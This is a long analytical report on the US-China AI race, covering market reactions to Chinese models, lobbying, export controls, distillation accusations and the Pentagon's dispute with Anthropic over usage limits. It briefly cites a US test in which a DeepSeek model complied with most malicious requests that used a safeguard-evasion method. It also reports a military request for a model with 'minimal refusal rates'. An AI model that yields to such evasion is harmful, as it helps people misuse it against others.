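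DeepSeek's nationality seems to have mattered more for what governments did than for what the labs did. If R1 had come from a Californian company, it would probably not have prompted a presidential warning or been banned from government computers. Washington would probably also have been less receptive to a complaint like the one OpenAI made on January 29, when it suggested that DeepSeek might have trained on its models' outputs. This judgment is based on a few cases, and it doesn't rule out that fear of China made an American response somewhat faster or larger.

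### Beijing and its new champion

Liang attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang, on the day R1 came out, and he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs in February. The premier's office must have invited him before R1 was famous, so DeepSeek's earlier models had probably already attracted official attention.

Local governments soon began using R1. Shenzhen's Futian district, for example, introduced 70 "AI employees" that used DeepSeek's models to do office tasks. Companies adopted it quickly too. Between March and July 2025, Zhao asked 925 listed Chinese companies on public investor forums whether they used DeepSeek. Of the 922 that replied, 23.2% said they had deployed it and 31.6% said they planned to. Some may have exaggerated, since both investors and officials liked to hear that companies were using DeepSeek.

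DeepSeek also lost some freedom as a result of its success. The Information reported in March 2025 that some of its employees could no longer travel abroad freely. In August the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems with the chips had delayed the model. If these reports are right, the state became more involved after DeepSeek's success, and this slowed the lab down.

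### Did later Chinese releases have the same effect?

Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all released strong open-weight models later in 2025, and none caused a sell-off comparable to the one in January. *DeepSeek-V4* (Weijin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% when DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. Analysts quoted in a Reuters story in Deccan Herald said markets now expected cheap, efficient models and new competitors. In January 2025, by contrast, American technology shares were expensive, investors expected a few companies to stay in front, and few investors had heard of DeepSeek.

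Kimi K3 caused the next large reaction, in July 2026. Taboga compares share prices around the two releases without adjusting them for other news.

| | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |

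Taboga argues that R1 gave new information about the cost of making AI, while K3 only added another supplier at existing prices. K3 was cheaper per token than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that a standard set of tests cost only 29% less to run. The same tests cost nearly four times as much on K3 as on xAI's Grok 4.5. On this view, K3 mainly threatened companies that depended on selling similar models, such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, lost little.

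Zhipu and MiniMax were not listed in January 2025, so the comparison cannot show whether they might have fallen then too. The July window also included company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. With those cautions, the American companies that develop AI mostly did worse in July than in January 2025, and Nvidia did much better. That is closer to what one would expect if investors had begun to worry about competition between models rather than demand for chips.

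Customers' choice of models also changed. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the traffic on OpenRouter when R1 came out and 62% a year later. By July 2026 their share had fallen to 23%, although their total use had grown nearly fortyfold since R1. These shares exaggerate the change because OpenRouter's users can switch models more easily than most customers. But the labs reacted to R1 long before they lost much of their share there, which suggests that they were responding to a threat rather than to lost sales.

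Within days of K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which outscored K3 on a leading index of AI tests. Some commentators suspect that American labs hold back finished models until a rival's release, but Taboga found no public evidence of this. At most, K3 affected when Opus 5 was released. Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it had too little compute to meet demand for K3.

American officials responded faster to Moonshot's Kimi K3 than they had to DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. By July 17 Trump's adviser David Sacks had said that K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation (Constantin, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, 2026). Five days later Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips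 for Kimi K3*, 2026). Officials also considered procurement restrictions and security warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models.

On July 24, Nvidia and many other American technology companies, including most of the AI labs, published an open letter on the drawbacks of restricting open-weight models. Some signers had a business interest in these models, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs them and OpenAI and Google publish their own. Neither fear of losing customers nor fear of China explains why the labs signed, because broad restrictions would have shielded them from cheap Chinese competitors at home.

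## Is the race with China a cause of Western racing or an argument for it?

David Sacks cited Kimi K3 to warn about both China and American regulation. Skeptics of the race narrative consider such warnings an excuse, because a company can say that any rule it dislikes would help China. Its defenders reply that the danger is real regardless of who benefits from mentioning it. A threat can be real and still be useful to companies, so the best evidence of their motives is what they say in private and what they support against their own interests.

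### The case against the race narrative

American companies were citing China as a reason not to regulate them well before ChatGPT. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) reports that a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing in 2018. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he was to answer that a breakup "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that new antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former defense officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. Meanwhile, Beijing was tightening its own antitrust enforcement and data protection rules.

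*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation of the companies and investors who promote the story, so the two works are not independent. However, the investigation also criticizes a network that includes Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, which paid for think tanks that influenced President Biden's China policy. That makes it more credible on this point.

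In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts that national security matters and asks whether removing rules improves it. He calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, every month of extra speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would. This makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and the benefits of speed outweigh the dangers of less oversight.

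Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He points out that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages understate differences in ability, but a lead of about half a year is short compared with the time a government needs to write new safety rules after scrapping the old ones. His evidence that rules can help innovation is weaker, because much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation.

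### The case for taking the rivalry seriously

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would decide which countries hold power. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up to AGI" and called for a trillion-dollar program of data centers and power plants to stay ahead. Because his argument does not require China to be racing already, critics who show that Beijing now cares more about using AI in factories answer only part of it.

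The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt led, reached a similar conclusion in 2021. It recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer, key members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Trump's officials are divided on AGI but also describe a race. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

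Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies develop AI quickly together, deny their rivals advanced chips, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for reform. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out the company's case in more detail, arguing that repression has always needed many people to carry it out and that AI could remove that limit. It adds that if a Chinese lab had built Anthropic's Mythos model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a system that finds and exploits software flaws by itself.

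The essay also argues for a large lead on safety grounds. When labs are level, they feel more pressure to release models without adequate precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic therefore wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The essay adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

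ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that the predicted decisive moment keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, but the newer essay gives 2028. A forecast that slips by a year or two is not a sign of bad faith, but Anthropic's case for urgency depends on the next two years being decisive and would be much weaker if the competition lasted for decades.

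Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that anyone can win a lasting lead. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on factories and manufacturing experience. This supports Anthropic's case, because its plan relies more on chips than on secret methods. An AI that rapidly improved itself could also make a short lead last, though Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down.

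### One reason for many requests

According to Transformer, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars from the US government in 2017, warning intelligence officials that OpenAI would otherwise fall behind an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China. One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch. OpenAI's private messages mostly support that conclusion, since its founders worried far more about Google than about China. Altman may still have believed some of what he said, because Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also had a "government project" in mind as a possible later step.

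In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the race with China as an argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before release. The firm paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI (2025) cited China in support of nearly everything it wanted. It asked for protection from state laws, naming SB 1047 as an example, and warned that 781 AI bills were pending in the states. It also asked the government to buy more AI and help pay for data centers. On copyright, it argued that Chinese developers would use everyone's data anyway, and that the race was "effectively over" if American companies could not. The submission also proposed changing college savings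 plans to cover training for air-conditioning technicians. Some of these may be good ideas, but the contest with China probably does not depend on all of them.

OpenAI's position on state laws has since softened. In May 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI labs, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Chris Lehane, who had signed the 2025 submission, said that similar laws in several big states would amount to a national standard. This is partly consistent with the earlier complaint about conflicting rules. But OpenAI had also warned in the submission that state laws could burden American companies more than Chinese ones, and the Illinois bill does not remove that problem.

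Other companies have also cited China in support of policies that would benefit them.

| Who cites China | What they want | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | Chip sales |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| OpenAI | Protection from state laws, access to copyrighted data, government purchases | Lower costs and a large customer |
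| Meta, through the American Edge Project | No patchwork of state laws | Fewer rules |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Contracts |

Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite chip policies, and each says its preferred policy would help the United States beat China. Fear of China alone cannot explain both positions, whereas the companies' commercial interests are consistent with both. This doesn't prove that anyone is lying, because people easily believe that their company's interests match their country's.

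The same argument has reached elections. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It has raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation also warned in 2025 that China would win the race without it, but the ban did not become law.

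### Three calls to the president

The race with China can be an effective argument against government oversight of AI, as a dispute in May 2026 shows. Trump was about to sign an order that would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Trump explained that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way. Sacks, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg had all reportedly called him (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

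The order was very mild. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, quote a passage in the draft that ruled out any mandatory license for new models. They accept that a lab which took part would release its models later than one that did not. But the danger from China was a poor reason to reject this delay, because a 90-day review is well under half the eight-month lead that the government's own testers had measured that spring, and a lab could keep working on its next model while it waited.

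It may not have been the real reason either. One person told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". The White House released a version of the order on June 2, less than two weeks later, so the calls delayed the order briefly and may have led to some changes in the text.

Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the original order. Musk and Zuckerberg run competing labs, and all four companies say America must stay ahead. If fear of China determined a lab's position on safety testing, we would expect them to have agreed.

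### Signs of sincere belief

Anthropic's support for export controls has put it at odds with some of its business partners. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided". Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, belongs to a trade council that has opposed tightening them. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, belongs to the same council, yet OpenAI's 2025 submission supported strict controls on chips for China. This suggests that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was only repeating what its allies wanted to hear.

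But neither lab sells chips, so the controls do them little direct harm, while weakening Chinese competitors and possibly leaving more chips for American buyers. Anthropic's support for government testing is somewhat better evidence, since a company that used China only as an excuse would have had no reason to accept a possible delay. But Anthropic also had something to gain from testing. Kahn reports that the White House had already stopped it from giving more companies access to Mythos, and a formal process might have been easier to live with than case-by-case decisions.

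The best evidence that concern about China is sincere comes from officials. The Biden administration imposed its first broad chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, when the AI labs had little revenue to protect. According to Transformer, the people behind the controls included Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford. The controls reduced Nvidia's sales, and officials privately gave reporters the same reason they acted on. Aschenbrenner's sincerity is harder to judge. Soon after his essay appeared, he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He would have made the same investments whether he believed the essay or wrote it to attract clients.

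### What the belief has done in policy

The US export controls of October 2022 restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Under Biden, their purpose was to keep China from reaching AGI first. Trump's officials still spoke of a race but meant something different by it. Sacks has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", a goal that is a reason to sell chips.

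The AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and more government purchases of AI, and it discourages states from making AI laws. OpenAI had asked for much of this. But the overlap is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because Just Security found concern about China in nearly every submission on the plan, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to remove obstacles to AI before OpenAI wrote its submission.

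Washington's national security experts were angry when Nvidia resumed selling H20 chips to China at about the same time, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Rendall and colleagues see the later permission to sell the stronger H200 as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. The race narrative can be used to justify both selling chips and banning them, so it does not determine policy by itself, but it does make policies that slow American developers harder to defend.

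A dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has moved the government back toward restrictions. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. By May 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

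A complaint about broken terms of service had become a national security matter. Sources disagree about how much Chinese labs owe to distillation. In November, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report, quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

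Also in November, Washington closed a gap in its chip controls that had let Chinese labs rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centers instead of importing them. Since November 19, data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies need a license for advanced AI chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. If so, the rule would slow a frontier lab more than most safety proposals would, but it puts pressure only on the labs that are behind.

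### Would American labs slow down without China?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he expected AGI in a year or two, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave even odds of it by the end of the decade. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, he said he couldn't, because of "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology, at a similar pace" (reported in Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*). He also said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between "me and Demis", and he was very confident they could work it out (quoted by SmarterX).

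There are good reasons to doubt this prediction. Amodei and Hassabis would need OpenAI, Meta and xAI to slow down too, and Zuckerberg and Musk had reportedly opposed even a voluntary review. Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute and can pay only if it keeps growing. Hassabis declared "wartime" in 2023 because of OpenAI, and OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a rumor about Anthropic. China played no part in either decision. In Gan's model, three labs in one country race even without a foreign rival.

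Armstrong and colleagues' ratio of lead to enmity helps explain what a larger lead over China could achieve. If tighter chip controls doubled the American lead but also made China more hostile to an American win, American labs could still take more precautions unless Chinese enmity doubled too. Enmity cannot exceed 1 in the model, so it cannot double if it is already above 0.5. In that case, the controls would make the race safer, and to that extent the model supports Anthropic's position.

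However, a lab also has to stay ahead of its closest American competitor. If that competitor is a few weeks behind, an extra year's lead over China gives the lab no room to slow down. Anthropic's plan would therefore make AI development safer only if the American labs agreed to use the time for safety, or a government made them.

The accusations of distillation also weaken the claim that China would press ahead whatever America did. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale copying. If American labs slowed down, a Chinese lab that learns much from their models would have less to learn from. It would continue and might still catch up, but more slowly than its recent progress suggests.

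If China left the race, AI labs would probably change their behavior less than US policymakers would. The labs would still compete for customers and investors, but opponents of a testing rule would need arguments other than China, such as cost or delay. Some politicians would still oppose the rule.

### How an argument becomes a cause

A company can cite China to win a contract without believing its own warning. But an official who accepts the warning may restrict exports, repeal a safety rule or fund a program, and Chinese leaders then have to respond. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which each country mistakes the other's defensive measures for aggression. Each response then seems to confirm the original warning.

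China's drive to make its own chips may already be an example of part of this process. Chan traces it to the American controls. Anthropic disagrees, pointing out that Beijing started its "Made in China 2025" strategy and a national chip fund years before the controls. Both may be partly right, since the controls could have led Beijing to pursue an existing policy much harder. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which tougher American measures lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

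The narrative may also weaken the position of people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told her and her colleagues that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. This is one person's remark, but it fits Rendall and colleagues' concern that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

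Nobody has shown that Beijing has made that choice. The effect on Chinese labs is clearer, because they now plan their releases around American chip rules, and American labs compete with the resulting models. If American companies stopped citing China, those rules would still be in force, and Chinese labs would still be adapting their models to domestic chips.

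## Are defense contracts turning the US government into a source of race pressure?

In March 2025 OpenAI cited the race with China when it asked the US government to buy more AI. Four months later the Defense Department signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These contracts are too small to make a frontier lab hurry, but they put pressure on labs not to limit what the military may do with their models, because a lab that does can be replaced by a competitor.

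### From prototypes to classified networks

Each of the July 2025 contracts was worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the four companies would help the department develop AI workflows for important national security missions. In December the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff can use commercial models for unclassified work.

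More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. That averages at most about 77 prompts per person, or less than one per working day, so many users were probably just trying it out.

At first, Anthropic was the only one of the four whose models also ran in the department's classified systems, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. Analysts used Claude to examine intelligence data in Palantir's Maven system.

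In January 2026 the Defense Department adopted a strategy to speed up its use of AI in fighting, intelligence and office work. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not forbid any legal use of their AI.

Eight companies agreed in May 2026 to supply AI for the department's classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, the start-up Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic was not among them. Officials said the agreements would help make the US military an "AI-first fighting force". DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had permission to run their systems on those networks.

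### What the military asked for

The Intercept, an American news site, sued the department for its contracts with the four labs and obtained more than 400 pages. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the labs agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" throughout the armed forces. The planned uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and "warfighting". These prototypes later became the basis for the tools on the classified networks.

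The department also expects the labs to help the armed forces use what they build. In a social media post, Penfrat (2026) quotes a report by the German news site heise that OpenAI employees work inside military command structures. A lab with staff in a command can learn what officers need before its competitors do, and that advantage may be worth more to the lab than the fee.

Many of the pages are heavily blacked out. OpenAI's contract is also the only one for classified networks that the government has released so far, so outsiders can't compare the terms that different labs accepted.

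In an updated version of OpenAI's contract, the department asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. A military customer has an ordinary reason to want this, since commercial models often decline to discuss weapons and a soldier may need an answer. But refusals are also one of the main ways labs prevent misuse, so the department would have been paying OpenAI to weaken a precaution.

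It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to the clause. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI and the department both deny that it did. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the department removed the clause after OpenAI rejected it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The document is therefore good evidence that the military wanted the clause, but poor evidence that OpenAI agreed to it.

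### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. A September 2026 court opinion gives the fullest account of what followed, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion.

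On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the classified networks.

OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Documents that The Intercept obtained show that OpenAI had signed an expanded contract on February 6, so it was probably well into its own talks before Anthropic's collapsed and may not have had to hurry.

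Hegseth made the label formal on March 3. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

The department mainly argued that it must be able to rely on its software for any lawful use. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and trained parameters. He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record say that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable its software. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had declined tasks from government users more than once.

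Anthropic replied that it has no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude, and suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding. It said the government was punishing it for opposing two uses of its technology. It also said Congress had written the law against hostile states and other bad actors, not against an American company that is open about its limits.

Michael's worry is reasonable, because a commander should not find out during an operation that a supplier objects to it. But the department could have dealt with the problem by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The label also restricted what other companies could use.

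### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. They reached opposite results within a month.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law | Defense procurement statute with a narrower definition of risk | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
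| Decision | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the department, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The label was retaliation for criticism | A supplier can be a risk without bad motives |

Judge Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government. She saw no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Kelley reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) that she called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation".

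The Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took the word to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. By that definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to decline a task. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive acts.

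Katsas answered Anthropic's point about the missing kill switch by pointing out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior anew in each version, and that the department can't use models that "remain trapped in amber". The department could keep an old version that Anthropic could no longer change, but its AI would soon be outdated. A military customer that needs every new version depends on its supplier's future decisions in a way that a buyer of trucks does not.

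The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. That is hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's finding. But the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings stand. Anthropic remains excluded because one valid label is enough to exclude it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse still expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s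 Case Next?*, 2026).

### Potential value and money committed

For the Brookings study *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026, 1,319 of them from the Defense Department. The department's contracts had a potential value of $90.7 billion, almost 99% of the federal total. But all federal agencies together had obligated, or legally committed to pay, only $7.2 billion.

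| | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Defense AI contracts, potential value | $90.7 billion | The most that the department could spend under them |
| AI contracts of all federal agencies, obligated | $7.2 billion | Money committed over about 30 months |
| The four lab contracts of July 2025 | $800 million | The combined upper limit |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Sales in three months |

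Potential value is misleading because it counts every order and extension that a contract allows, whether or not the government uses them. Most of it is in contracts under which the department agrees on a price separately for each order. The department can try a product with a few small orders and then stop, and the total will still include the full amount the contract allows.

The money goes mainly to large, established contractors rather than frontier labs. By 2024, these contractors already included Palantir and the consulting firms Booz Allen Hamilton and Accenture. Some of them pay labs for models, but Denford and colleagues don't trace these payments. Their search would also miss contracts that buy AI without naming it, and count contracts in which AI plays only a small part.

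Even if labs had received all of the $7.2 billion, it would come to about $240 million a month, while Anthropic alone earned about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. The most Anthropic could have received from its 2025 contract is roughly what it now earns in a day. The contract mattered more when Anthropic signed it, because the company was much smaller then.

The amount that federal agencies obligate for AI each month has also risen about sevenfold, from about $34 million in the previous period that Denford and colleagues studied, January 2022 to September 2023. If the department places most of the orders that its contracts allow, it could become an important customer. Until then, a lab that wants to grow has much more to gain from businesses that pay for its models every month.

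### Losing the contract or being shut out

The department's leverage comes from its power to shut Anthropic out. Anthropic could have given up the contract itself at little cost, but being shut out could cost it much more. The label bars the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for it, and many large American companies do some work for the military. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on a defense project. Denford and colleagues add that the label effectively ended Anthropic's work for the rest of the federal government too.

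Nolan reports that Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the risks in its share prospectus. But its commercial results show little damage so far. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the label, though it might have grown faster without it. The third-quarter slowdown came too late to be an obvious effect of the label.

Anthropic's case also comes close to the test of cutting off one channel of pressure and observing what a developer does. Anthropic presented at least three new models in the nine months after the label, so its defense work evidently did not determine how fast it released them. The test is imperfect because Anthropic lost its defense revenue but still wanted to stay ahead of China and hoped to win in court.

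Neither the money nor the threat persuaded Anthropic to change its terms. The threat may work better on other companies. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle sell the government much more than AI models, so they would risk losing more business by refusing. A young company such as Reflection has no commercial revenue on Anthropic's scale to fall back on. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, likewise says the majority's reading makes the law a potentially coercive procurement tool. CCIA represents companies that sell to the government, so it has an interest in limiting the law, but it describes the incentive correctly.

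There is no direct evidence that fear made any of the eight companies sign in May. They may have wanted the work, or agreed that the government should decide which lawful uses to allow. If OpenAI's account of the "minimal refusal rates" clause is accurate, a supplier could reject a military demand and keep its contract. But OpenAI signed the expanded contract three weeks before Hegseth labeled Anthropic, when no American lab had yet seen what could happen to a company that refused.

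Exclusion is still the stronger form of leverage. The department would need to spend many times more before a frontier lab depended on its business, whereas a label costs it almost no money and affects a lab's other customers at once.

### Replacing one lab with its competitors

However, the label also created work for the military, because Claude was already part of many systems. The 180 days ended on September 2. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Replacing Anthropic took about seven months. The BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using the company's tools, in a story republished as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*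 (2026).

Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. He said the leading lab can change every month, so the department might have chosen one that then fell behind. He now wants several suppliers and compares them openly. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

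Michael had obvious reasons to praise the replacements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's restrictions, such as its inability to connect to an email inbox, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the other labs. By July GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users, according to a Nextgov headline. The department added ChatGPT and Grok to it in August.

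With several models on the same platform, a lab that falls behind can lose military users, much as it can lose developers on a commercial marketplace. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, welcomes having several models because users can compare answers and learn each model's weaknesses. Competition for military users gives labs another reason to release improvements quickly, though competition for business customers already gives them a much stronger one.

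The effect on conditions of use matters more. While Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, the department would lose a tool its analysts relied on if it rejected Anthropic's terms. Once OpenAI, Google and xAI were available, it could reject one lab's terms and keep working. A refusal by any one lab now disrupts the department less than Anthropic's did, and each lab knows that a competitor is ready to take over its work.

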